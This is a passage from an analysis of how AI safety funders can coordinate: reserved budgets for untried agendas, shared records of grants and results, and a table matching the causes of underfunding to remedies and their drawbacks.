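Each funder could reserve part of its budget for untried agendas, without the group having to agree on particular ones. If all five funders in the example reserved 20%, together they would explore at a rate of one funder's full budget a year and complete the efficient amount of exploration in ten years. In the symmetric equilibrium, they complete less than a fifth of that amount in the same time.

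A reserve works because its money can't be spent on the safe option and because it gives staff permission to make grants that will probably fail. Manifund's Falcon Fund is a small example of money set aside for quick decisions. Its sole grantmaker, Marcus Abramovitch, had $500,000 for grants mostly between $25,000 and $150,000, and aimed to decide within a week.

Funders might spend the reserve just because they have it. Some agendas are too unlikely to succeed to deserve a trial, even by the group's standards, so unspent money should carry over to the next year. Funders can also relabel ordinary grants as exploration, or all spend their reserves on the same fashionable agenda. An outside reviewer could check whether the money went to work that had no other support, though this would take up scarce grantmaking time.

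### Shared records of grants and results

Shared databases help most when funders miss good proposals or repeat one another's failures. The website grantmaking.ai lists AI safety projects that need money, along with reviewers' opinions, so new donors don't have to start from nothing. Lightcone Commons imports applications from it and from other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes projects that its recommenders would have supported with a larger budget (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025).

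A list of unfunded proposals helps funders find projects that nobody else is supporting, but it does not give them any more reason to pay for one. Publishing results can even encourage waiting, as in the North Sea simulations. The most useful addition would probably be a confidential record of how much each funder would contribute to a project and how likely it thinks the project is to succeed. A neutral organisation could compare the answers and contact the funders only if their combined offers covered the cost. It would also learn when a project went unfunded because nobody thought it was worth trying, rather than because of free-riding.

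### Choosing a remedy

The right arrangement depends on why an agenda has no money, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

| Why the agenda lacks support | What would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders would each pay alone, but hope another will | Assign responsibility or split the bill | A funder can understate its interest to pay less |
| No funder would pay alone, but the group would gain | Assurance contract, or an exchange of projects | One refusal may block the work |
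| Funders give up too early after failures | Subsidy that rises as the belief falls, or a pool with money committed in advance | The pioneer may exaggerate its doubts, and funders may stay out of the pool |
| Funders explore slowly while they watch one another | Rotation or reserved budgets | Reserved money may go to poor agendas |
| Researchers gain too little from success | Prize | Success must be easy to define, and teams need money until they achieve it |
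| Funders have too few staff | Shared evaluators and fast grants by individuals | Judgements may become too similar |
| Funders miss proposals or repeat failures | Shared records of grants and results | Better information can encourage waiting |
| Most funders doubt the agenda, but a few believe in it | Separate budgets for independent evaluators | Evaluators may also fund harmful work |
| Funders think the work is dangerous | Joint assessment of the risks before anyone pays | Excessive caution can block useful work |
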